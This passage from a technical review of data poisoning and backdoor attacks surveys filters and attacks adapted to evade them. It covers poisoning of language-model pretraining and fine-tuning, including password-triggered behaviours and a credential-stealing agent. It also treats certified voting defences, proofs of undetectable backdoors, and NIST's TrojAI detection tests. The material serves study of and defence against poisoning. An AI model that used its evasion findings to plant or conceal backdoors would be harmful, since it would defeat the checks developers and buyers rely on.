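where the $\mu$ are the groups' average representations, $\sigma^2$ limits how much each group varies in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the label. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent, the averages have to be about 8$\sigma$ apart. If it is 0.1 per cent, they have to be about 77$\sigma$ apart. The condition is sufficient and not strictly necessary, but it shows how clean records can hide poison even when they do nothing to weaken the backdoor.

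The cap example shows this too. With 100 clean photographs instead of eight, split evenly between $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, the face number varies more than the cap number, so the direction $v$ becomes $(1,0)$. Every clean photograph then scores 1 and the two poisoned ones score 0, so the filter removes three clean photographs and keeps both poisoned ones.

### Activation clustering

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, also start by training a model on the untrusted data and recording the output of its last hidden layer for every record. They compress each output to ten numbers, then use k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to split the records under each label into two groups, putting records with similar outputs together. With the ten photographs above, the groups would be the eight clean ones and the two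 with caps.

The algorithm always produces two groups, even from clean data, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poison. The most reliable test in the paper is to train another model without the suspect group and have it classify that group. If $l$ of the records get the label they came with and $p$ get the most common other label, the score is

$$\frac{l}{p},$$

and a value below 1 points to poison. For example, suppose that the suspect group contains 200 pictures labelled as speed-limit signs. If the new model calls 10 of them speed-limit signs and 180 of them stop signs, the score is $10/180$, or about 0.06. In the experiments, poisoned groups mostly scored close to zero and clean ones between 3.5 and 316.

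On handwritten digits with 10 per cent poison, the method sorted nearly 100 per cent of the records correctly, compared with 59 per cent for clustering the raw images. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. It also worked when the digits 7, 8 and 9 shared one label. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues repaired a model by giving the poisoned digits their true labels and continuing training. This took 14 passes over those records, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the whole dataset.

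These results are impressive, but they come from attacks that used a lot of poison. Poisoned records made up at least 10 per cent of the records with the affected label in every test, and in the traffic-sign test a smaller share did not produce a working backdoor. In the example with 100 clean photographs, k-means would separate the two kinds of face and group the poisoned records with one of them.

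### Attacks designed to blend in

In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) found a way for an attacker who controls only the data to get around the method of Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, who had seen no obvious way to do so. The Army Research Office and the Office of Naval Research helped to fund Qi and Xie's work.

Both filters depend on the trigger outweighing everything else in the picture when the model classifies it. Qi and colleagues added some pictures that contained the trigger but kept their correct labels, so the model had to weigh the trigger against the rest of the picture. This moved the poisoned records' representations closer to those of clean ones. The correctly labelled pictures would normally weaken the backdoor too, so the researchers used faint or partial triggers in the training data and the full trigger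 in testing.

They tried this on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled pictures (0.3 per cent of the dataset) plus 150 or 300 correctly labelled ones. The table shows the share of mislabelled pictures each filter removed, averaged over three runs. SCAn and SPECTRE are later filters built on the same principle.

| Filter | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blended image | Adapted blended image | Adapted patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
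| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96 per cent of the poison in each of the study's six ordinary attacks, while discarding 0.2 per cent of the clean pictures. It removed almost none of the poison in the adapted attacks. After filtering and retraining, the attack success rate was still at least 93 per cent for the adapted patch and at least 62 per cent for the adapted blended image with every filter.

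The adaptation made the attack less effective when no filter was used. The adapted blended image succeeded 76.5 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for the ordinary version. The filters also began to work again when Qi and colleagues raised the number of mislabelled pictures to 1,000, since so many copies of one pattern are hard to disguise. But an attacker who needs only a small number of records would have no reason to plant that many.

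Filters built to find mislabelled pictures can fail when the poisoned pictures are correctly labelled, which is known as clean-label poisoning. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested one such filter, spectral signatures, against this kind of poisoning. The test made detection easier by specifying which label contained the poison and allowing the filter to flag 135 pictures when only 100 were poisoned. For most pairs of labels, the filter found none of the poisoned pictures, and at best it found almost half.

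### A few hundred records among millions

The datasets in these tests held tens of thousands of records at most. In a web-scale dataset, even a small rate of false alarms produces a very large number of them. If a filter catches a share $r$ of the $m$ poisoned records and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the clean ones, the share of flagged records that really are poisoned is

$$\frac{rm}{rm + f(n-m)}.$$

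A filter that wrongly flags 1 per cent of 400 million records discards 4 million. If 400 records are poisoned and the filter catches every one, only about one flagged record in 10,000 is poisoned. A reviewer who spent one second on each would need over 1,100 hours, more than six months of full-time work. Even at SPECTRE's rate of 0.2 per cent, the filter would wrongly flag 800,000 records.

Some filters also discard records from data that contains no poison. In Qi and colleagues' tests on clean data, SPECTRE removed 1.5 per cent of the pictures. Spectral signatures removed 15 per cent, because it takes a fixed number from every label. Activation clustering can also flag clean data as poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that one of activation clustering's measures, which rates how distinctly the records under a label split into two groups,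 gave many clean sets higher scores than sets containing backdoor images.

Losing 1 per cent of a dataset may not matter much in itself, and strict hash checks discard far more. Which records are lost probably matters more, because filters flag unusual records and some of those are valuable, like the dozen pictures of Frank without his hat that would stop a model from relying on the hat. Removing them could turn the hat into a natural trigger, one that no attacker planted.

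A developer who accepts the losses still gains some protection. If an attack needs $k$ poisoned records to get through and the filter catches a share $r$, the attacker has to plant

$$\frac{k}{1-r}$$

of them. A filter that catches 90 per cent therefore raises 250 documents to 2,500. At the rate at which Graf and colleagues estimate that planted comments reach a training set, that means commenting on nearly two million pages instead of nearly 200,000. A filter that catches 10 per cent, like spectral signatures against the adapted patch, raises the requirement only from 250 to 278.

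*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for large datasets. An attacker can backdoor a CLIP model by poisoning 0.01 per cent of its training data, or about 330 pictures in a dataset the size of CC-3M. Existing filters failed to find the poisoned records, but a traditional outlier detector found them easily because they lie in unusually sparse regions of the model's internal space. The detector compares how crowded each record's neighbourhood is with how crowded its neighbours' are. It could clean CC-3M in 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. If the time grew in proportion to the number of pictures, 400 million would take about 30 hours, so computing power need not be an obstacle.

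Huang and colleagues also found that the original CC-3M dataset contained a backdoor nobody had planted on purpose, and that a popular open model had learned it. A filter's alarm therefore isn't proof of an attack. *TraceGuard* (2026), a newer filter for captioned pictures, doesn't need to be given the poisoning rate and suppressed a range of attacks across 19 configurations. Its listed limits include false alarms on clean data and attacks designed with the filter in mind, which were also problems for the older methods.

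### Filtering text

Spectral signatures and activation clustering detect poison by comparing records that share a label. Pretraining text has no such labels, and developers' usual filters look for poor writing rather than poison. These filters can still catch poisoned text that an attacker has not disguised. *Winter Soldier* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on language model pretraining that does not disguise its poisoned text, and a standard quality classifier rejected all of it.

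Well-written poison is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 ordinary ones from a dataset of mathematical problems. The poison consisted of sensible questions and answers on relevant subjects. The researchers set three detectors of unusual text to flag 2 per cent of the examples, about the true proportion of poison. Most configurations found no poison at all. The best had an F1 score of 0.378, where F1 is

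$$\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

$P$ is the share of flagged examples that are poisoned, and $R$ is the share of poisoned examples that the detector flags. Even that configuration failed to flag most of the poisoned examples.

Another approach discards the records on which the model has the highest loss during training, on the theory that it learns ordinary tasks faster than backdoors. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) tested this on 10,000 records, 1 per cent of them poisoned to make a model refuse certain requests. Discarding the half with the highest loss removed 48 per cent of the poisoned records, about what random deletion would achieve. Refusing is easier to learn than writing a full answer, so these poisoned records did not have unusually high loss.

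Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, make the strongest case against relying on text filters. Their attack adapts subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's writing even though the text appears unrelated to that trait. The poison survived 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which a different model paraphrased every record. The researchers report that even someone who knows exactly how they inserted the poison cannot filter it out, and that the method can plant behaviours that a password activates. They recommend inspecting the trained model as well as the data. Paraphrasing can still help against cruder attacks, as Graf and colleagues found with nonsense strings, but it fails if the poison doesn't depend on particular wording.

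### Training settings that resist poison

A developer who can't find the poison can try to make the model less sensitive to it. *Mithridates* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2023) does this with the search that most developers already run to find the settings that make a model most accurate. The settings include the learning rate, the number of records in each training step and the amount of random noise added to the labels.

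They begin with an audit. The developer poisons copies of the training set at increasing rates, trains a model on each and finds the rate at which the backdoor reaches about half its maximum success. The test trigger covers 5 per cent of the input, which makes it easier to learn than any trigger a real attacker would be likely to use, so real attacks should need more poison. The developer then searches for settings $\lambda$ that maximise

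$$\alpha\, A_{\text{clean}}(\lambda) \;-\; (1-\alpha)\, A_{\text{backdoor}}(\lambda),$$

where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is clean accuracy, $A_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the attack success rate and $\alpha$ sets how much the developer values one over the other. A final audit measures the improvement. The paper reports its results as percentages, and the table converts them into numbers of records.

| Dataset | Training records | Poisoned records needed before | Poisoned records needed after | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
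|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (pairs of texts) | 2,490 | 10 | 39 | 1.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 3 | 16 | 2.8 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 60,000 | 21 | 72 | 2.2 |
| CelebA (smiling faces) | 162,770 | about 50 | about 200 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | about 50 | about 130 | 3.3 |

The new settings multiplied the number of poisoned records an attacker needs by 2.5 to 5.3. On CIFAR-10, they also improved resistance to four attacks that were more realistic, by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. These gains are modest if an attacker can plant records easily, since needing 16 pictures instead of 3 would stop very few attackers. Increasing resistance roughly tenfold on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points, and increasing it a hundredfold lowered accuracy by 42.

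The audits also give some evidence on whether poisoned records have less effect in larger datasets. ImageNet has over 500 times as many records as RTE, but the backdoor needed only about five times as many poisoned records. The tasks and models differ too much for a firm conclusion, though the result is consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data.

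Settings that stop a model from learning a few poisoned records also make it worse at learning from a few genuine ones. When Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cut the cat pictures in CIFAR-10 to 500, the resistant settings reduced accuracy on cats. They suggest collecting more balanced data, or adding fairness as another goal of the search.

The main search required training 360 models for each dataset. This is practical when one model takes ten minutes to train, as with CIFAR-10, but no developer could pretrain a large language model 360 times. Other training defences can withstand more poisoned data, but they require larger changes to the training process, and one makes training 3 to 12 times slower.

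### Tracing a behaviour back to its records

Once a model has misbehaved, the developer has a clue that the filters lacked. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) starts from a few known examples of unsafe text and ranks every training record by its influence on them. If $\nabla \ell(z)$ is the change in the weights that training on record $z$ calls for, and $z^{*}$ is an example of the bad behaviour, a simple version of the influence score is

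$$\nabla \ell(z) \cdot \nabla \ell(z^{*}).$$

A high score means training on $z$ moves the weights in a direction that makes the bad behaviour more likely. The Sleeper Agent attack on images builds its poison by comparing directions in the same way.

Researchers usually have to plant bad records themselves to test whether tracing works, because nobody knows which records in a real dataset caused a given behaviour. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) hides a small set of harmful or backdoored examples in a much larger clean dataset and checks how many of them the tracing method ranks near the top.

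*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) is a rare test on data that nobody had poisoned on purpose. The researchers examined the preference data used in the later training of OLMo 2, an open language model, and compared records using the model's internal activations. They found that flawed records had taught the model to comply with harmful requests when a prompt also contained a distraction. Removing the records they identified reduced this behaviour by 63 per cent without harming any ability they tested. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in those records reduced it by 78 per cent, but modestly reduced the model's abilities when done on a large scale.

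Discarding everything written by the source models that had caused the problem worked best, with a reduction of 85 per cent. Knowing where the records came from therefore helped more than judging them one at a time, which is a good argument for keeping track of sources. The researchers have not tested the method on other kinds of later training.

Tracing helps less against a deliberate backdoor, because someone has to see the behaviour before tracing it. The method found OLMo 2's fault without advance knowledge of it by grouping similar behaviours, although a person still had to pick out the worrying groups. A backdoor with a secret trigger may produce no examples to group until the attacker uses the trigger.

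### Making a model unlearn what it learned from them

Retraining a large model without the poisoned records may cost too much, so researchers have developed unlearning methods, which adjust a finished model's weights to cancel the influence of particular records. Unlike general attempts to remove a backdoor from a finished model, these methods start with some of the poisoned records already identified.

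*MUBox* (2025) compared unlearning methods on a CIFAR-10 model and found that their success varied considerably with the type of attack, even when they were given the exact list of poisoned records. One method worked on 2,500 mislabelled pictures but damaged the model's ordinary accuracy when there were 5,000.

A developer will probably have found only some of the poisoned records. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that retraining from scratch, normally the gold standard, can then fail because the remaining poisoned records plant the backdoor again. Their method uses the identified records to try to remove the trigger's entire effect. On average it reduced the model's accuracy by 1.41 per cent, compared with 5.68 per cent for the earlier method it builds on.

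Their warning about retraining is consistent with the results of Tran and colleagues, whose retrained network was almost free of the backdoor although 57 poisoned pictures remained. Whether the backdoor returns depends on how many poisoned records are left and how many the attack needs. Fifty-seven CIFAR-10 pictures with a small mark were too few for the attack to work, but 57 faces with glasses were enough in a dataset of 600,000.

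## Mathematical results: what can be guaranteed and what cannot be detected

Researchers can test a filter only against known attacks, and Qi and colleagues showed how easily a new attack can overturn good results. A mathematical proof covers every attack that fits its assumptions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Some proofs provide a certificate, which guarantees that a model's answer cannot change unless an attacker alters more than a stated number of training records. Others show that no practical test can find certain backdoors.

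### One record, one vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) obtains certificates by training many models instead of one. A fixed rule divides the training records into $k$ parts. For pictures, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by $k$ and uses the remainder as the number of the part. The developer trains a separate model on each part. Every model then votes on a new picture's class, and the class with the most votes wins.

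Each record is assigned to a part based only on its own contents, so adding one does not move the others. An attacker may be able to choose which part a poisoned record enters, but the record can enter only one, so at worst it changes one model's vote. To ensure that the other models come out exactly as before, Levine and Feizi sort the records in each part and fix the random numbers used in training.

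Suppose that 100 models vote on a photograph, with 70 votes for the leading name, 20 for the runner-up and 10 for others. In the worst case, each added record takes a vote from the leader and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the gap of 50 by two. After 24 added records, the leader is still ahead by 46 to 44. After 25 the score is 45 to 45, so the answer survives only if ties favour the leader. In general, if the leader has $n_1$ votes, the runner-up has $n_2$ and ties favour the leader, the answer survives $r$ added or removed records as long as

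$$n_1 - r \;\geq\; n_2 + r, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \;\leq\; \frac{n_1 - n_2}{2}.$$

If ties favour the runner-up, the left side of the first inequality must be strictly larger. Altering a record counts as two changes, a removal and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts. The outcome of the vote in the example therefore stays the same even if 12 records are altered.

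This argument holds whatever the poisoned records contain. A crude false label and a clean-label picture made by some future method can each change only one vote. The developer also doesn't need clean data to calculate the certificate. If the dataset already contains 24 added records, removing them would not change the answer.

The guarantee also covers backdoors, according to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), assuming that the trigger would not fool models trained without poisoned data. But the developer has to calculate the certificate for the picture that contains the trigger. Levine and Feizi's published figures are for ordinary test pictures, and an odd object might split the models' vote more evenly. A certified answer can also be wrong, for example if most of the models have learned a natural trigger such as Frank's hat.

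### What the guarantee costs

A certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, so a developer who wants large certificates needs many parts. Each model then learns from less data and makes more mistakes. In the table of Levine and Feizi's results, the median certificate is the number of changes at which half the test pictures still have a correct and guaranteed answer.

| Dataset | Changes covered | Parts | Median certificate | Accuracy of the vote | Average accuracy of one model |
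|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Added or removed records | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% | 77.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Added or removed records | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% | 49.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed records | 50 | 9 | 70.2% | 56.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Added or removed records | 250 | 5 | 55.7% | 35.2% |
| German traffic signs | Added or removed records | 50 | 20 | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | False labels only | 1,000 | 392 | 89.0% | 75.8% |
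| German traffic signs | False labels only | 400 | 176 | 95.8% | 83.6% |

A model can learn to recognise handwritten digits from a few dozen examples. CIFAR-10 is harder, and dividing it into 250 parts instead of 50 reduced both the accuracy and the median certificate. Even with 50 parts, the vote was right only 70 per cent of the time, while the ordinary networks Tran and colleagues trained on the same dataset reached 92 to 93 per cent.

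The results are much better if the attacker, such as a dishonest contractor, can change labels but not pictures. Every model can then learn visual features from all the pictures without their labels, so the developer has to divide only the labels among the models. This version does not protect against split-view poisoning, which swaps the pictures.

Most attacks that succeed in experiments use more poison than these certificates cover. For CIFAR-10, the median certificate covers nine added pictures or four altered ones, far fewer than the 50 to 500 that Sleeper Agent altered. It would cover the three poisoned records that partly worked in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's audit, but their test trigger was unusually easy to learn. An attack that exceeds the certificate may still fail, because the calculation assumes every poisoned record captures a vote.

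Face recognition shows why larger certificates are hard to get. A certificate covering the 57 photographs with glasses in Chen and colleagues' experiment would require a lead of at least 114 votes, so the training data would have to be split into at least 114 parts. With about 470 photographs per person in their dataset, each model would have to learn each face from about four.

A larger dataset helps with this. If a usable model needs $s$ records, a dataset of $n$ records can supply $n/s$ parts, and the largest possible certificate is

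$$\frac{n}{2s}.$$

When a developer divides the training data among several models, the number of poisoned records the defence is guaranteed to withstand grows in proportion to the dataset. The number needed to backdoor a single model barely grew with dataset size in Souly and colleagues' experiments. A larger dataset can therefore protect a developer who divides the data and accepts the loss of accuracy.

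Later researchers have improved on the method, but there may be little room to go further. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each record in several models according to a plan. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the models' internals to calculate how much damage false labels could do, whereas Levine and Feizi assume that any change to a model's training data can flip its vote. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, Levine and Feizi's method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that its models need as little data as possible to learn.

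### Certificates for language models

Dividing pretraining data among separate language models would require each one to be much smaller. To withstand 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 500 models. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens. Dividing those tokens among 500 models would leave 520 million for each, which by the Chinchilla rule is enough for 26 million parameters.

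Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, avoid this by dividing only the fine-tuning data. They used 50,000 examples that teach an agent which of 150 software tools to call, and fine-tuned 500 copies of a pretrained billion-parameter model on 100 examples each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the agent call a different tool.

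That is more than the 30 to 90 poisoned records that were enough in most of Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning tests, but fewer than the 750 or more that Pallakonda and colleagues needed for their credential-stealing agent. Those attacks targeted single models on other tasks, so the comparison gives only a sense of scale.

The vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer instead of 0.3. Ghitu and Wicker cut the time to about a sixth by fine-tuning only the last three layers, but accuracy fell to 54 per cent and the median certificate to 163.

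The certificate does not cover pretraining. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so if that model had a backdoor, every copy could inherit it and vote for the attacker's answer.

Choosing a tool resembles classification, but guarantees for free text are much weaker because changing one token can change everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker also trained 20 copies of a small model on human preferences between answers. With basic voting, they could guarantee an average of about six tokens per answer if one record was changed, and half a token if nine were changed.

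It is easier to guarantee that a model will not produce one particular harmful text. In the earlier example, an attacker has to move 25 votes to bring the runner-up level with the leader, but 30 to do the same for an answer that starts with only 10 votes. Against specified harmful replies, the guarantee for the same 20 copies lasted about 21 tokens with one changed record and nine tokens with nine changed records. A harmful reply in different words would need its own guarantee.

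Voting may protect models better than the certificates guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned a tenth of the preference data, far more than a vote among 20 copies of the model is guaranteed to withstand. The most successful attack on a single model worked 48.9 per cent of the time, but it worked only 5.7 per cent of the time against the 20 copies. This result comes from experiments with one kind of attack, and a different attack might do better.

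### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Certificates are useful to a developer who controls training, but a customer who buys a finished model can only test it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain conditions, no practical test will detect a backdoor. In the paper, a firm trains a model for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the firm can slightly change any input to make the model give whatever answer the firm wants. If the customer is a bank, the firm could sell loan applicants a tiny change to their applications, such as different final digits in the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

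Let $h$ be an honestly trained model and $\tilde{h}$ the backdoored one. A test $A$ outputs 1 if it classes a model as backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test,

$$\Big|\Pr[A(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[A(h) = 1]\Big| \;\leq\; \text{a negligible amount}.$$

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter, roughly the length of the key. "Negligible" means the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any such polynomial. A test with unlimited time might still succeed.

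The first of their two main theorems applies to any model, but its tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. This standard assumption in cryptography is enough to build digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The firm adds a signature check to the model:

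$$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = \begin{cases} \text{the answer encoded by } y & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y), \\ h(w, y, \sigma) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $w$ is most of the input, and $y$ and $\sigma$ are small parts of it that the attacker can change. A tester would have to forge a signature to see the model behave differently from the original. Someone who opened the model file might notice the signature check, but could not work out an input that passes it. The firm can also build the network so that further training by the usual method leaves its weights unchanged, in which case retraining on clean data would not remove the backdoor.

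In the second theorem, the tester can see everything, including the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. But the theorem covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose weights the training program draws at random and never adjusts. The firm runs the agreed program on the agreed data and cheats only when drawing those weights, by hiding a pattern in them that the key exploits. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard even for quantum computers. For another, it assumes that the planted clique problem is hard, meaning that no efficient program can find a group of fully interconnected points hidden in a large random graph.

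If these assumptions hold, no universal test for backdoors is possible. But the theorems do not show that a firm could hide a backdoor in a modern deep network from an inspector with full access, because training adjusts all of that network's layers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call their second construction a proof of concept. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that Draguns and colleagues (2024) have since written cryptographic functions directly into the weights of transformers. An inspector can read those weights but may have no efficient way to work out the trigger.

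Unlike a ball cap, each of these triggers is a precise set of small changes to the numbers in the input, so the attacker has to edit the file that the model receives. That is easy for a loan applicant but probably very difficult for someone walking past a camera.

### Why the theorems do not extend to poisoned data

An attacker who can only add training records cannot attach a signature check or choose a network's random weights, so the victim's training program has to learn the trigger from the poisoned records. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues thought this would probably make the backdoor detectable, and cited the spectral signatures filter as evidence. That evidence is weak because Qi and colleagues' adapted attacks evaded the same filter.

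Kaneko makes a stronger argument in an October 2026 preprint. Suppose an attacker uses a secret rule to decide which inputs are triggers, and poisons the data only by labelling examples according to that rule. If training on $m$ of these examples plants a working backdoor, the training program has learned the rule from $m$ examples. A defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too complicated for any efficient program to learn, the victim's model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

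Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the attacker's backdoored models told new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 per cent. The hard rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorised many of the training examples, but neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing on new lists.

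The proof is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes the defender has as many representative, labelled examples as the attacker used, and a defender who had those would usually know about the attack already. Kaneko tested defenders who had to find their own examples by searching the backdoored model. These defenders could reconstruct triggers that combined up to eight phrases, but most attempts failed with ten.

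Kaneko's proof also does not cover attacks that optimise the training inputs for a secret trigger, as Sleeper Agent does with correctly labelled pictures. It is therefore still unknown whether someone who can only add records could make a backdoor undetectable in Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' sense.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A customer could ask the training firm to prove that it ran the agreed program, using random numbers the customer supplies. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training, and that the approach is hard to apply when the customer needs the firm's expertise as well as its computers. The proof would not help against poisoned records, because honest training on poisoned data would pass the check.

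A defender can also neutralise any backdoor while using the model, without first establishing whether there is one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues propose adding random noise to the input several times and averaging the model's outputs. If the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor, the model gives nearly the same average output with or without that change. But an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change, and enough noise to hide a pair of sunglasses would probably hide much of the face as well. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that a malicious trainer can also corrupt the model's answers to every input near a chosen one, so the average would be wrong too.

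One proposed defence is to query the model on random inputs far from the suspicious one and calculate the answer from those outputs. Suppose the correct output is known to change linearly with the input. The defender draws a line through the suspicious input and picks two random points on it. If the model's output is 14 at distance 2 and 16 at distance 3, the output at distance 0 should be 10, whatever the model gives there. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

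The method chooses the points so that each one, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input. A model that is accurate on average will therefore usually be right about them, even if an attacker has corrupted its answer to the suspicious input. The number of questions does not increase with the number of values in each input, so the method can take much less computation than training a new model. However, small errors at the random points become larger errors in the calculated answer.

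Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that this method works against any backdoor in a sufficiently accurate model, including an undetectable one. The defender can check the accuracy with a few random examples, but must assume that the correct answers follow a suitable pattern. The proofs cover answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions of the input, and some simple yes-or-no rules such as shallow decision trees. No such formula is known for matching faces to names, so the method cannot yet remove a backdoor like the one in the Army's ball-cap example.

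## Government blind tests: searching a finished model for a backdoor

Buyers rarely see a model's training data, so they can usually examine only the finished model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' theorem rules out a test that catches every possible backdoor, but a test might still catch most of those that people actually plant. IARPA's TrojAI programme measured how often tests caught planted backdoors. The programme started in 2020, and IARPA extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them.

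### How the tests worked

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests with help from Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and other institutions. According to Reese and colleagues, the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with a backdoor. The smallest had a few layers, and the largest were language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Each round of the competition covered one kind of model, such as image classifiers, object detectors or malware detectors.

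Research teams built detectors, programs that took in a model and returned the probability that it contained a backdoor. In each round, the testers published some of the models and identified which had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their programs in sealed packages, and NIST ran them on machines with no internet connection. The researchers never saw the secret models, so they couldn't search them for backdoors by hand.

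Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours, so they might have tuned their detectors to the test set by trial and error. To check for this, NIST held back a second secret set, which it used less often.

The testers also tried to remove easy clues. They trained models from different random starting weights where they could, because a detector can compare fine-tuned copies of one public model with the original. In some later rounds they published only one clean model and one backdoored model as examples.

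At first NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which is $-\log q$ for each model, where $q$ is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Answering "50 per cent" every time scores 0.69, and the early target was half of that. The measure penalises confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent a lot of time making their detectors' probabilities less extreme. One detector in the August 2020 round scored 6.19, far worse than guessing, although it ranked the models fairly well.

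NIST later switched to ROC-AUC, which depends only on the ranking. If $s$ is the score a detector gives a model, then, leaving ties aside,

$$\text{ROC-AUC} = \Pr\big[\,s(\text{backdoored model}) > s(\text{clean model})\,\big].$$

Given one clean model and one backdoored model, a detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.9 scores the backdoored one higher nine times out of ten. A buyer with a single model still has to decide what score is high enough to reject it.

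The even split between clean and backdoored models also makes detectors look more useful than they would be to most buyers. If a detector catches 90 per cent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, nine out of ten of its alarms in such a test will be correct. If only one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, fewer than one in 100 of its alarms will be correct.

### Trigger reconstruction

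Trigger reconstruction, the more successful of the programme's two main approaches, searches for the smallest change to an input that forces a particular answer. Wang and colleagues published the best-known version, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. It needs the model and some clean pictures, but no poisoned ones.

The method relies on the backdoor being a shortcut. Getting a clean model to label a picture of a stop sign as a speed-limit sign normally requires changing much of the picture, but a patch the size of a Post-it note is enough in a model with Gu and colleagues' backdoor.

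To look for such a patch, the defender picks a possible target label $t$ and sets up a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which determines how much of the pattern replaces the original picture there. With $\odot$ for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, the altered version of picture $x_i$ is

$$x_i' = (1-m)\odot x_i + m \odot p.$$

The search then minimises

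$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i'),\,t\big) \;+\; \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

over $m$ and $p$. The first part is small when the model $f$ gives the answer $t$ for all $N$ altered pictures. The second adds up the values in the mask, so it penalises large changes, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The calculation works like training, except that the model's weights stay fixed while the mask and pattern change. Some versions add a third part. The one in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), for example, also penalises ragged masks.

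The defender repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) and *BELT* (2023) both describe the usual comparison, an anomaly index:

$$\frac{\lvert\, \text{smallest mask} - \text{median mask} \,\rvert}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a mask's size from the median. Suppose a model has seven labels, and their masks cover 12, 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 pixels. The median is 95 and the MAD is 10, so the 12-pixel mask has an index of $83/14.826$, or about 5.6, which makes its label suspicious. The 80-pixel mask has an index of only 1.0.

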